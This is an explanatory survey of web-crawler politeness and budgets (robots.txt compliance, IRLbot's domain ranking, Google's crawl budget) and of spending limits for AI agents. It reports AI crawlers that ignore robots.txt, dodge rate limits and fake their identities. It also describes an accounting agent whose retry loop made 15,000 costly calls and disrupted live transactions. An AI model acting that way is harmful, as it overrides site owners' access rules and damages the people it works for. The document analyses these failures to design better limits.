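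Commenting on a reprint of Mueller and colleagues' post, the Wikipedia editor HaeB partly blamed the Foundation, which offers Wikipedia's text as a bulk download but had offered nothing similar for media files for over a decade. The text download saves the Foundation's servers millions of separate requests. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that is available in bulk, and that companies probably prefer one tool that works on every site. Both points can be true, since a bulk download reduces the load only if crawler operators look for it.

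The Wikimedia Foundation's new robot policy allowed a crawler two simultaneous connections for media files and 25 megabits a second, which comes to 270 gigabytes a day. Wikimedia held 144 million media files. Even if they averaged one megabyte each, a crawler within the limit would need about 530 days to copy them. A limit that protects the servers can make a legitimate large job impractical if there is no other way to do it.

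Smaller sites have fewer options. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes open-source software projects that were struggling with aggressive AI crawlers and, unlike some companies, could not realistically sue. Montti's *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (2026) reports a 300% surge in automated traffic that brought site owners no new revenue. This figure is hard to convert into server load without knowing which pages the bots requested.

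### Which crawlers obey

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested compliance by changing a site's robots.txt rules and watching how bots responded. After a baseline period, the researchers asked for a 30-second delay between requests, then restricted access to parts of the site, and finally closed the whole site to most bots. A bot that visits once an hour meets the 30-second delay even if it never reads the file, so the researchers compared the gaps between each bot's requests with those in the baseline period.

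Bots were more likely to comply with the delay than with the stricter rules. A likely explanation is that waiting only slows a crawler down, while obeying a ban means going without the data. Crawlers that collect data for search engine optimisation (getting sites to rank higher in search results) complied the most.

Other reports suggest that a substantial minority of bots ignore robots.txt. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining robots.txt*, reports that 15% of AI fetchers in Europe ignored it. That figure does not measure how much load those fetchers cause, since one aggressive crawler can send more requests than hundreds of careful ones. Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers visiting Wikimedia's sites follow links that robots.txt excludes, get around rate limits and use false identities.

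More site owners have been closing their sites to AI. According to Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September 2026, nearly four in ten of the world's top sites are closed to AI crawlers that follow the rules. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. If the figure is about right, voluntary restraint is hard to sustain, because an operator who obeys robots.txt loses access to a large part of the web that competitors can keep crawling until sites detect and block them.

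### Pages fetched for one user

AI assistants have also raised the question of what counts as a crawler. When someone asks an assistant about a web page, a program downloads that page for that one person. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reports that OpenAI's fetcher was reaching sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply because a user starts the request.

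RFC 9309 does not settle whether an AI agent counts as a crawler when it opens one page because its user asked for it. Koster and colleagues define crawlers as "automated clients", which would include the agent. But their example of a crawler is a search engine that follows links from page to page to build an index, and their example of an ordinary client is a browser that displays a page. The agent has something in common with both.

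Agent operators compare an agent fetching a page for a user to a browser. The user could have opened the page by hand, and robots.txt has never applied to people. Browsers already block advertisements and read pages aloud to blind users automatically, and nobody expects them to check robots.txt first. One fetch for one reader also puts about as much load on the server as one visit. An owner who wrote a rule to keep a page out of a training set may not have meant to stop a reader from getting a summary of it.

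Site owners reply that the comparison fails when the agent decides what to open. A person who asks a broad question may not have chosen any of the thirty pages the agent downloads, and would not have read that many unaided. Human visitors may also see advertisements, subscribe or donate, which helps pay for the server. Owners also cannot easily verify that a request comes from a waiting user, and if claiming this is enough to escape the rules, other bots have a reason to claim it.

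An early example is Fish Search, an addition to the Mosaic browser that automatically followed links to find what its user was looking for. Koster listed it among his examples of how not to run a robot, because one copy had retrieved 25 documents in under a minute. He also objected that it filled in search forms indiscriminately, so a search for "cars" might go to a database of computer science PhDs. His complaint was about the program's effect on servers, so it made no difference that a user was present.

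Even if an assistant's operator believes that a user's request overrides a "disallow" line, it seems right for the operator to limit the rate of requests to each server and stop when a server returns 429. Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant about the same news story within an hour, and the assistant opens the article separately for each of them. The publisher's server receives about 28 requests a second. The operator could often prevent this by downloading the article once and reusing the copy for a few minutes, which 100,000 people with separate browsers couldn't do.

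The operators' argument is strongest when the agent fetches a single page the user named. It weakens as the agent chooses more of the pages itself, and a research agent that follows links for an hour is doing what a crawler does.

### Identifying the agent

A site owner who wants different rules for search engines, training crawlers and users' agents has to tell them apart, usually by the User-Agent line, the name that a program sends with each request. The program's author chooses that name, and Petrillo and Müller point out that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". If a site blocks the name because of an impostor's behaviour, it can block the real AIbot too.

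Server owners can check the name a crawler gives against its IP address if the operator publishes a list of its addresses. *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (Petrosyan, 2026), a directory updated in December 2026, gives the names and official address ranges of the major AI crawlers. This check works for a company that sends requests from its own data centres, but not for an agent that runs on a user's laptop, because the agent's requests come from a home IP address and may look exactly like a browser's.

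A cryptographic signature would be harder to fake than a crawler's name. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to develop a standard way for bots to prove their identity. In the approach it took up, the operator signs each request with a private key and publishes a matching public key so that sites can check the signature. An impostor without the private key cannot produce a valid signature. Knowing who sent a request lets a site owner set a separate limit for each operator, but the method does not make any operator send fewer requests.

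Other work deals with what a crawler may do with a page. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a robots.txt line, introduced by the internet company Cloudflare, that lets site owners state separate preferences for search, AI training and use as input to an AI system. The last category could cover an assistant that fetches a page for a user. Crawlers can ignore this line, as they can the rest of the file.

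Wikimedia now gives operators a reason to identify themselves. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), a copy of a notice from that March, announced rate limits across the interfaces programs use to read Wikimedia's sites. Unidentified senders, who made about 33% of the requests to those interfaces, would get a low limit. Programs that identified themselves or logged in would get a higher one, and bots that Wikipedia's volunteer community had approved would be exempt. The server enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the sender's goodwill, though a sender who spreads requests over many addresses may still escape them.

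The Foundation used to advise bots not to log in, because anonymous requests are easier to answer from stored copies. It reversed that advice so that it could tell who was sending the traffic, accepting that this might be less efficient. It directs companies that need large volumes to a paid service, and has signed agreements with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Mining the commons* accepts that charging for heavy use looks like common sense, but compares the agreements to the enclosure of common land, in which private owners fenced off what everyone had shared.

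## Why did fixed page caps fail large crawls, and what replaced them?

A page cap limits the total number of pages a crawler takes from a server, unlike politeness rules, which limit how quickly it takes them. Gomes and Silva's cap of 5,000 addresses per site suited their crawl of the Portuguese web, where few sites reached it. Lee and colleagues, who built IRLbot to crawl billions of pages across the whole web, rejected any fixed limit on pages per site or sites per domain. Instead, they gave each domain a budget that grew with its reputation, and they saved over-budget addresses for later.

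### Large sites that look like traps

A crawler that follows links in the order it finds them will eventually reach a site that generates endless pages. In Lee and colleagues' early experiments, such a site began to dominate the queue after three or four levels of links. A polite crawler then slows down because it has few other sites to rotate among. In *Around the Web in Six Weeks*, a 2015 study of IRLbot's largest crawl, Ahmed, Sparkman and colleagues report that IRLbot began to stall when fewer than 200,000 sites had pages waiting.

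A cap on pages per domain would end the crawl of an endless site, but it would also cut off some of the most useful sites on the web. When Lee and colleagues wrote, Yahoo reported 1.2 billion indexed objects within its own domain, and the blog host Blogspot claimed more than 50 million users, each with a separate hostname. By counts alone, Blogspot looks just like a spammer's domain that generates hostnames automatically. A cap low enough to stop the spammer would lose nearly all the blogs, and raising it to include them would let the spammer waste hundreds of millions of downloads.

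Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018) found in *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls* that 1,000 leading domains supplied about 5.5 billion of the 30 billion pages in Google's index in 2008, or 5.5 million pages each on average. A cap of 5,000 pages per domain would have kept at most 5 million of those 5.5 billion pages.

Lee and colleagues point out that small spam sites do little harm. Downloading a few worthless pages uses little of the crawler's resources, and other software can deal with them. The crawler only has to decide which domains may take up a large part of the crawl.

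### Names that cost nothing

A cap on each hostname fails because anyone who owns example.com can create a.example.com, b.example.com and so on for free, or configure the domain so that every possible name works. Cui and colleagues describe a page with 1,000 links, each to a different made-up hostname. If each of those pages has another 1,000 such links, the third level of links leads to 1,000³ addresses, or a billion. Each hostname has only one page, so even a cap of one page per hostname would let all of them through.

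Any per-name limit can fail in the same way. Someone can use at most the cap multiplied by their number of names, so the cap gives no protection if new names are free. Docker's per-session budgets for AI agents have the same weakness.

Lee and colleagues therefore gave one budget to all the hostnames under what they call a pay-level domain, a name that somebody has to buy from a registrar, such as example.com or example.co.uk. To recognise these domains, the crawler needs a list of endings that are not themselves for sale, such as co.uk. IRLbot's list had 1,761 endings. The designers also considered using IP addresses, but link farms (groups of sites set up to link to one another) could hold large blocks of them, and unrelated sites on one machine would count as a single site.

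Ahmed and colleagues later estimated how the numbers of addresses, hostnames and domains would grow if the crawl continued. For each kind, they measured how often a newly found link led to one the crawl had not seen before, and extrapolated the curve.

| Links found | Distinct addresses | Hostnames | Pay-level domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 billion (the 2007 crawl) | 41 billion | 642 million | 90 million |
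| 40 times as many | 1 trillion | 2 billion | 91 million |
| 1,918 times as many | 30 trillion | 5.2 billion | 91 million |

In this model, the numbers of addresses and hostnames grow without limit, while the number of domains levels off after another 1.6 million. The estimate extrapolates from a single 2007 crawl, so it leaves out domains registered since. But it supports the designers' assumption that a spammer can't own an unlimited number of domains.

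### The budget rule

IRLbot measures a domain's reputation by counting the other pay-level domains that link to it. A thousand links from one domain count once, so a spammer who wants a higher count must buy more domains or persuade other owners to add links. The crawler updates the counts as it finds new links and ranks the domains. In the 2007 crawl, a domain of rank r had this budget:

- B(r) = 10 + 9,990 × (10,000 − r) ÷ 9,999 pages per period, if r is 10,000 or less;
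- B(r) = 10 pages per period for every other domain.

The top domain gets 10,000 pages, the domain ranked 5,000th gets about 5,005, and the domain ranked 10,000th gets the default of 10. The crawler also waits less time between visits to domains with larger budgets, because otherwise it would admit their pages faster than it could politely download them. When a page redirects the crawler, the new address has to pass the budget check like any other link. Ahmed and colleagues explain that spam sites often used long redirect chains, which would have wasted bandwidth if the crawler had followed them immediately.

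A period is the time the crawler needs to work through one round of allowances. Lee and colleagues assume 33 million domains with an average budget of 11 pages, so one round is 363 million pages and takes about 33 hours at 3,100 pages a second. Periods are much shorter early in a crawl, when the crawler has found few domains.

The rule favors the top domains only modestly, even though budgets range from 10 to 10,000 pages per domain. The top 10,000 domains share about 50 million pages per period, while the other 33 million domains share about 330 million under the default budget. Lee and colleagues kept the preference modest because they didn't know how well the ranking would work and wanted to discover many obscure domains. They expected a real search engine might need to crawl large sites much more aggressively.

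### Postponing instead of discarding

A domain may rank low only because few people have linked to it yet, or because the crawler has not yet found their links. Lee and colleagues therefore kept addresses that exceeded their domain's budget and checked them again later, when the budget might be larger.

In earlier versions of IRLbot, the crawler put every over-budget address in one file. At the end of each period it read the whole file, took out the addresses that now fitted their budgets, and wrote the rest back. The file soon became too long for this. Each downloaded page yields about 6.5 new addresses, and the crawler uses up one address per download, so the backlog grows by about 5.5 addresses per page. After 8 billion pages it holds 44 billion addresses. At 110 bytes each, they take up 4.8 terabytes, and reading and writing that much every 33 hours requires a disk speed of 83 MB per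 second. In general, the speed this method needs is

2 × S × b × (L − 1) × N ÷ P,

where S is the number of pages crawled per second, b the bytes per address, L the new addresses per page, N the pages crawled so far and P the pages in one period. The formula applies once the crawl has passed its first full period. Because N is on top, the required speed keeps rising for as long as the crawl continues.

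The final design has a series of queues for future periods. Suppose there are ten queues, and the crawler finds 1,000 new addresses on a domain with a budget of 10. It puts ten addresses in each queue, starting with the next one, and the other 900 in the backlog file. If the domain had a budget of 10,000, all 1,000 addresses would go into the next queue.

The crawler opens the backlog file only after it has emptied all the queues. It then doubles the number of queues and distributes as much of the backlog among them as the budgets allow, so the interval between reads of the backlog also doubles. The backlog keeps growing, but because the crawler reads it less often, the required disk speed never exceeds 2 × S × b × (2L − 1), which is 8.2 MB per second with the same figures.

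| Pages crawled | Disk speed if the crawler rechecks every period | Upper limit if the intervals double |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.8 MB/s | 8.2 MB/s |
| 8 billion | 83 MB/s | 8.2 MB/s |
| 80 billion | 826 MB/s | 8.2 MB/s |

IRLbot could spare about 100 MB per second for this work, so the older method was close to its limit at 8 billion pages. These speeds come from a mathematical model, but Lee and colleagues also report that the older method became a bottleneck in actual crawls.

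Postponing pages also has drawbacks. When the 2007 crawl ended, about 35 billion known addresses were still waiting to be crawled, and they took up nearly four terabytes. Lee and colleagues wanted a crawler that would download the entire web given infinite time, but in a six-week crawl, many postponed pages are never downloaded. Unlike Gomes and Silva's permanent cutoff, though, postponement lets the crawler correct a wrong decision about a domain while the crawl is still running.

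The operator of an AI agent could also queue over-budget actions, but only those that can wait. A web page will probably still be there next week, but a half-finished database update may be more dangerous if the agent leaves it that long.

### The 41-day crawl

The 2007 crawl started from a single page at Texas A&M University and collected 6.38 billion pages from 33.8 million domains. It reached pages 31 links away from the start, whereas Gomes and Silva's crawler stopped after five.

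| Other domains that link to the domain | Average pages downloaded from it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 68 |
| 512,000 or more | 43,000 |

Lee and colleagues cite this pattern as evidence that the crawler gave more bandwidth to popular domains, as they had intended. But the budget can't explain all of it. A domain with one incoming link and a domain with two would almost always have had the same default of 10 pages per period, yet the average rose from 1.2 to 68. Domains with a single link may have had fewer pages, or the crawler may have found them later.

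The default was also less restrictive than it sounds, because it renewed each period. About 338,000 domains (1 per cent) supplied at least 3,044 pages each, although no more than 10,000 domains at a time could have a budget above 10.

Lee and colleagues explain that a site's coverage also depended on its links and on how many hosts and servers it had, since these determined how fast the crawler could politely visit. Microsoft's domain had the most incoming links, nearly three million, and supplied 37,755 pages. Blogspot ranked fifth and supplied 347,613, more than any other domain but still less than one page for every hundred of its users.

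This shows that one machine could finish a very large crawl with these budgets, but not that they worked better than a fixed cap, because Lee and colleagues ran no fixed-cap crawl. Their software could have run one, since it could give every domain an equal budget, but the test would have used weeks of the university's bandwidth. The closest evidence comes from early versions of IRLbot that had no ranking. Cui and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original crawler, recall that highly branching spam regularly kept those versions from getting far beyond the first page. That is a good reason to have some limit, but a fixed cap might have been enough to get past the spam.

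The total of 6.38 billion also counts pages by address, so identical pages at different addresses each count. IRLbot had no equivalent of Mercator's fingerprint test for copies, which Lee and colleagues left out partly because it can make mistakes. If two sites each have a page that contains only a link to "/index.html", a crawler using the test would drop one of the pages even though the links lead to different places. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which 20% to 40% of downloaded pages were unnecessary copies. If that range applied to IRLbot's crawl, between 1.3 and 2.6 billion of its pages were unnecessary.

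### Cheap domains and exchanged links

The ranking depends on domains costing money, but some are very cheap. Ahmed and colleagues compared how IRLbot and Google had divided their pages among top-level domains, such as .com and .edu. IRLbot had downloaded too much from .info, where spammers could register domains for 99 cents a year.

IRLbot had also taken too few pages from .edu and .gov. Universities and government offices have few domains, often with many pages on each, so as a group they received a small share despite their high ranks. This comparison uses Google's index as the standard, and Google could use information that IRLbot didn't have, such as which results people clicked on.

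A site owner can also obtain links without registering new domains. If N owners agree to link to one another, each gets N − 1 incoming links, so a few thousand participants can give one another a high rank. In *Purchased Fame*, Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) examined more than 50,000 websites and found thousands that belonged to private blog networks, which exist to supply such links.

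Cui and colleagues tested how much damage these tricks had done. They ranked the domains from the IRLbot crawl in four ways and opened the top 1,000 sites in each list to check for spam. IRLbot's own method, which ranks a domain by how many other domains link to it, put nine spam domains in the top 1,000. PageRank, the best-known alternative, divides each domain's influence among the sites it links to. Its top 1,000 contained about four and a half times as many spam domains, and its top ten included two domains full of advertising links.

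Further down the list, IRLbot's method did much worse. Around position 4,000, it ranked many domains connected with worldnews.com, which had spread its content over hundreds of domains that nearly all linked to one another. The articles appeared genuine, but Google gave these domains its lowest public score, zero, as it did 448 of the top 10,000 domains overall. Under the 2007 rule, the crawler may download about 6,000 pages per period from a domain ranked 4,000th, so a ranking mistake at that level can waste thousands of downloads.

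The method that worked best ranks each domain by the number of domains exactly two links away. If A links to B, B links to C, and A has no direct link to C, then A counts as a supporter of C. Domains that all link to one another are only one link apart, so they add nothing to each other's scores. Only one spam domain ranked in the top 1,000, and 32 domains with a Google score of zero ranked in the top 10,000. To compete, a link farm would need millions of domains instead of thousands, which would cost millions of dollars a year even at 99 cents each.

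Counting a domain's supporters three links away doesn't work, because a single link from a famous site then counts for too much. In the IRLbot data, the obscure domain hotsiteskey.info had obtained a link from the software company Adobe, and it had 15.6 million supporters at that distance, compared with 6.2 million for Google.

An exact count at two links took 70 hours on a four-core computer, too long for a crawler that has to keep updating its budgets. Cui and colleagues therefore selected one domain in 10,000 at random, counted how many of the selected domains supported each site, and multiplied by 10,000. This took 7.5 seconds, with an average error of about 1% for the leading domains. They had not yet tested this method in a running crawler. They acknowledge that judging what counts as spam was subjective, but the same ranking also performed best on a second crawl from 2009 and on a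 public blacklist of domains involved in email spam.

### Popular sites and useful pages

Keeping spam out of the top ranks does not ensure that the crawler downloads useful pages. A company site with many incoming links may have thousands of nearly empty pages, while an excellent site on an obscure subject may have only three incoming links. Lee and colleagues measured how many pages the crawler downloaded from each domain, but not how useful the pages were.

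*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) measured usefulness only for training language models. Ostendorff works at the Common Crawl Foundation, whose public web archive is a common source of training text. According to Common Crawl, the order of its crawl depends on harmonic centrality, a more elaborate measure of a site's links. Every other site adds 1 ÷ d to a site's score, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from that other site. A site that links directly adds 1, and a site two links away adds a half.

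In Ostendorff's simulations, choosing hosts by this score did only a little better than choosing them in random order, and it did worse on some measures of quality. But a few pages from a host gave a useful estimate of the rest. A crawler that sampled a few pages and then took more from the hosts with good samples collected several times as many high-quality pages per download as one that used centrality to decide how deeply to crawl each host. It beat crawling every host to the same depth, which is essentially a fixed cap, by a similar margin. Software judged the quality of each page in these simulations, so the results may not carry over to a search engine, which needs pages that people want to find.

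*Data Scout* (2026) is a crawler that collects pages on a chosen subject. In a trial on mathematics, it first surveyed up to 500 pages of each candidate subdomain, then used the results to decide whether to crawl further. About 48% of the surveys reached this fixed limit, but a large site that passed the survey could still get a deeper crawl. A spammer could try to defeat such a survey by placing good pages where the crawler is likely to look first.

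### Google's crawl budget

Google also uses the term "crawl budget", but its version combines how much crawling a server can bear with how much Google wants to do. IRLbot's designers handled the two separately. Google (2017) defined the budget as the number of URLs on a site that it can and wants to crawl. *Optimize your crawl budget*, Google's guide for owners of large sites, keeps both parts of that definition. Google's *Changelog* dates the guide's latest revision to July 2026 and describes it as a clarification.

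The crawl capacity limit restricts the total time a site's server spends holding connections open for Google. If the limit allows two connections at once and each page takes half a second, Google can download four pages a second. If the server slows to two seconds per page, the same limit allows only one page a second. Every site starts with the same cautious limit. Google raises it if the site responds reliably and Google wants more pages, and lowers it if responses slow down or the server returns errors.

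Crawl demand depends on the site's size and quality, how often it changes and how relevant it is compared with other sites. Google visits popular pages more often and returns to pages that may be out of date. If demand is low, Google leaves some of the crawl capacity unused, so in practice the budget is whichever is smaller, demand or capacity. Common Crawl reports a similar effect in its archive, where highly ranked domains tend to have too few pages because the crawler tries not to overload their servers.

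Unlike IRLbot, Google gives each hostname a separate budget, so someone who creates a million hostnames starts with a million default capacity limits. This is probably less dangerous than it would be under a plain page cap, because Google uses that capacity only if there is also demand for the pages. But Google doesn't publish its formula for demand, so outsiders can't check how well it resists made-up hostnames.

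Site owners can also influence the budget. Unless told otherwise, Google tries to crawl most of the addresses it knows on a site, so a calendar with endless pages can take up time that Google would otherwise spend on the site's real pages. If the owner blocks the calendar in robots.txt, Google keeps the calendar's addresses in its queue and crawls them once the owner removes the block. For a permanently removed page, Google recommends a "not found" response, which it treats as a strong signal not to crawl that address again.

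## How are spending limits on AI agents enforced, and how do they leak?

An AI agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill in minutes. *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultants, describes an agent that cost a financial company about $50,000. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) is a news story about the case, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details.

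The agent was assigned to reconcile anomalies in an accounting ledger and could read and write the company's billing databases. It came across a corrupted null (a marker for a missing value), and its tool for formatting the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent kept trying to correct the record, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive calls and disrupted live business transactions.

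The average call cost about $3.33, and the agent spent more than $830 a minute. A hard cap of $500 would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, probably within the first minute, but would not have undone any changes to the databases. Churchill also recommends that an agent stop and ask a person when it encounters an error it can't resolve.

Other runaway agents spend slowly. *Agent Contracts* describes a 2025 case in which two research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and spent $47,000, or only about $3 a minute. A rate limit of $10 a minute would have drastically slowed the accounting agent but not affected these two. A cap on total spending would have stopped all three.

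Billing data arrives too late to work well as a spending cap. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, logs a model call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. AWS customers can set automatic restrictions that apply when spending passes a budget, but these depend on how often AWS updates its figures. One practitioner estimated that a thief with a stolen key could spend $14,000 on model calls before the restriction took effect. At the accounting agent's pace, a day's delay would cost about $1.2 million.

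### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, along with 47 supporting entries, from 21 frameworks (software kits for building agents). The cases date from 2023 to April 2026.

Khan selected agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either a setting for limiting cost or tokens or a fault report whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each of these gave a loss in dollars or tokens, described how the failure happened, or included a developer's acknowledgement of the problem. The 47 supporting entries are 28 gaps that developers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

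Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight causes:

| Cause | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying | 27 | 12 |
| Users cannot see the true cost | 22 | 9 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
| Data storage multiplies the cost | 13 | 5 |
| The framework has no working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| An agent hands work to several others, which overspend | 11 | 6 |
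| The framework silently drops settings meant for the model provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media inflate the cost | 6 | 2 |

Some of these failures need only one call, so a limit on the number of steps would not have prevented them. In one case, an image encoded as text was 31 times too large for the model's context. In another, a component that monitored an agent sent a model up to 2 million tokens at once.

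The counts are less certain than they look. Two people independently assigned a cause to each entry, and they often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of entries on which the two people agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance alone gives 0. Here kappa was 0.44. If both people used the eight causes in roughly the proportions above, p_e is about 0.16 and p_o about 0.53, so they agreed on only about half the entries. They agreed best on hidden costs (0.78) and media (0.65). Retry loops lead by just five entries, and a different pair of readers might not put them first.

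Agreement was much higher (0.84) on a simpler set of labels, such as "bug report" or "feature request". But those labels do not correspond exactly to the split between 63 confirmed cases and 47 supporting entries, and Khan warns that the figure of 63 depends partly on what counts as a confirmed case.

The catalogue does not show how often budget overruns happen, because Khan chose projects partly for their budget problems and there is no count of the runs that stayed within budget. As a check, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects, whether or not they showed signs of trouble, and found relevant reports in 12. But that figure counts a project with one overrun in a million runs the same as a project that overspends every day. Catalogue entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, though the number of people using agents also grew.

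The most expensive case in the catalogue cost about $2,150, far less than the accounting agent's bill, but companies probably don't report their most expensive failures on a public website. Khan also found no case in which a framework stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it, which is unsurprising because users whose budgets work have no reason to file fault reports.

### Checking after a call or reserving before it

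The simplest spending limit adds up the cost after each call and stops the agent once the total reaches the cap. If the cap is B and no call costs more than c, an agent that makes one call at a time can spend almost B + c. With n calls running at once, the total can approach B + nc.

Checking the cap after every call would have been good enough for the accounting agent. If each call cost $3.33, a $500 cap would have limited spending to about $503. The overshoot matters more when a single call can use a large part of the budget. In a test of *Agent Contracts*, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it, because the software could count a call's tokens only after the call ended.

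Khan tested five existing tools on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. Each tool ran the loop 30 times and exceeded the cap every time. Three of them limited only the number of steps or turns, which is a poor measure of cost. In a related test, one such limit overshot by as much as 1,395% of the cap. The other two tools tracked dollars but checked spending after each call. A sixth tool, which Khan wrote, reserves money in advance and never exceeded the cap.

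The 30 runs are weaker evidence than they appear, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same output each time, but the tool also stayed within its cap in 160 runs with more varied output.

Reservation works like the hold that a hotel places on a guest's credit card:

1. Before a call, the program estimates the most it could cost. It estimates the number of input tokens, assumes the longest output the call allows, and multiplies each by its price.
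2. If the remaining budget is smaller than this maximum, the program refuses the call.
3. Otherwise, it sets the maximum aside and makes the call.
4. When the call ends, the program deducts the actual cost and releases the rest. This is settlement.

Suppose a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A call with 20,000 input tokens and a limit of 8,000 output tokens can cost at most $0.10 + $0.20 = $0.30, so the program reserves 30 cents. If the model produces only 1,000 output tokens, the call costs 12.5 cents and the other 17.5 cents return to the budget.

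The program makes a new reservation only if settled spending plus all open reservations, including the new one, will not exceed the cap. If each call costs no more than its reservation, settling it can't raise this total, so the total stays within the cap. Chen and colleagues designed a gateway that applies the same idea to tokens. Ordinary code estimates the usage, so the limit does not depend on whether an agent can forecast its own use.

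Settlement is harder when it is unclear whether a call happened. The connection may fail after the provider has done the work but before the result arrives. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation only if the call definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement is available, it charges the full reservation. It also does not retry the call automatically, because a retry might duplicate a purchase or a message. These rules may overcharge the budget, but they avoid giving an agent fresh allowance each time a connection fails.

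### Two agents with one dollar

A check that sets nothing aside fails when several agents share a budget. Suppose two agents have $1.00 left between them, and each wants to make a call that costs 80 cents:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the balance and finds enough | | $1.00 |
| 2 | | Checks the balance and finds enough | $1.00 |
| 3 | Makes its call | Makes its call | $1.00 |
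| 4 | Records 80 cents | | $0.20 |
| 5 | | Records 80 cents | −$0.60 |

The agents have spent $1.60, although each checked the budget correctly. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on which steps happen first. If agent A had recorded its spending before agent B checked, agent B would have found only 20 cents and stopped. A model call can take many seconds, so other agents have plenty of time to check the old balance. Ten agents in the same position could spend $8.00.

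The solution is to check the balance and reserve the money in one step that no other agent can interrupt. A program usually does this with a lock, which makes the other agents wait. Agent A then reserves 80 cents, and agent B finds 20 cents available. The lock only needs to cover the reservation, so several agents can still make their calls at the same time.

Khan tested this with three agents running at once. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and the programs that reserved funds set aside 31 units per call. Each program ran 30 times.

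| How the agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls allowed, out of 3 | Average spending | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| One counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| One counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate budgets of 20 each, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate budgets of about 33 each, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |

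Spending exceeded the limit in all 30 runs with the unlocked counter, but never with a locked counter (in either programming language) or with separate budgets. The locked Rust version spent so little because its prompt was much shorter, so its spending isn't comparable with the others.

The experiment shows how the race happens but not how often it happens in practice, because the model's output hardly varied. The unlocked counter allows overspending only when the three calls together cost more than the budget, so a developer who tests it with a large budget may never notice the fault.

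Both safe approaches also blocked useful work. Two calls would have cost 46 of the 60 units in the budget, but each call had to reserve 31, so the locked counter allowed only one. If a refused agent had waited for that call to settle, 37 units would have been left, enough for its reservation. With separate budgets of 20 units, no agent could reserve 31, so none could start.

Khan's tool offers an extra safeguard for programs written in Rust. It represents a budget as an object that the program can spend or divide but not copy. If a developer gives the same budget to two agents, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. The safeguard adds nothing for a single agent, where a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates performed equally well. The tool also doesn't directly help users of the 21 frameworks in the catalogue, none of which is written in Rust.

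### The price of caution

A reservation has to cover the most a call could cost, which is usually much more than the actual cost. Khan's default method estimates input tokens from the length of the request, adds a safety margin, and assumes the model will write as much as the call allows. Khan puts the usual reservation at four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls had reservations many times their actual cost.

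This matters more when more calls run at once. Suppose an agent has $10, each call costs 10 cents, and each reservation is 50 cents. If the agent makes one call at a time, it can make 96 calls, spending $9.60, before too little remains for another reservation. If it tries to make 100 calls at once, the program allows only 20.

Khan saw the same effect in a test with a real agent framework and a cap of five cents. The agent completed 22 of 40 tasks and spent 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents was slightly less than a typical reservation, although a typical call cost only about a fifth of a cent.

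More accurate estimates reduce the problem. A method that learns from earlier calls lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting tokens exactly brought it close to the actual cost, but added an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. An agent that makes 500 calls in a row would take 8 to 14 minutes longer.

Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem, because it can make a reservation too small. Some models generate reasoning tokens that the user never sees but still pays for. Khan reports that the ordinary output limit does not restrict these tokens on several providers' reasoning models. At $25 per million output tokens, a program that expects at most 1,000 tokens reserves 2.5 cents for output. If the model also produces 20,000 reasoning tokens, the output costs 52.5 cents. Khan found that initial estimates for such models could be wrong by a factor of ten. If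 the provider has a setting that limits reasoning, an operator can use it and include the limit in the reservation.

The settled cost can also be wrong. If an agent cancels a response partway through, the provider's final usage figures may never arrive. A provider may also add text to a request after the agent sends it, change how it divides text into tokens, or raise its prices during a run. Khan's tool guarantees only that provider-reported spending stays within the cap, and only if the estimates are high enough. Operators still have to compare the recorded costs with the bill.

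### Dividing a budget among agents

Many agents start other agents and give each one part of the work. If every new agent received a fresh budget, the total could grow without limit, as a web crawl can when each hostname has its own cap and new hostnames are free to create.

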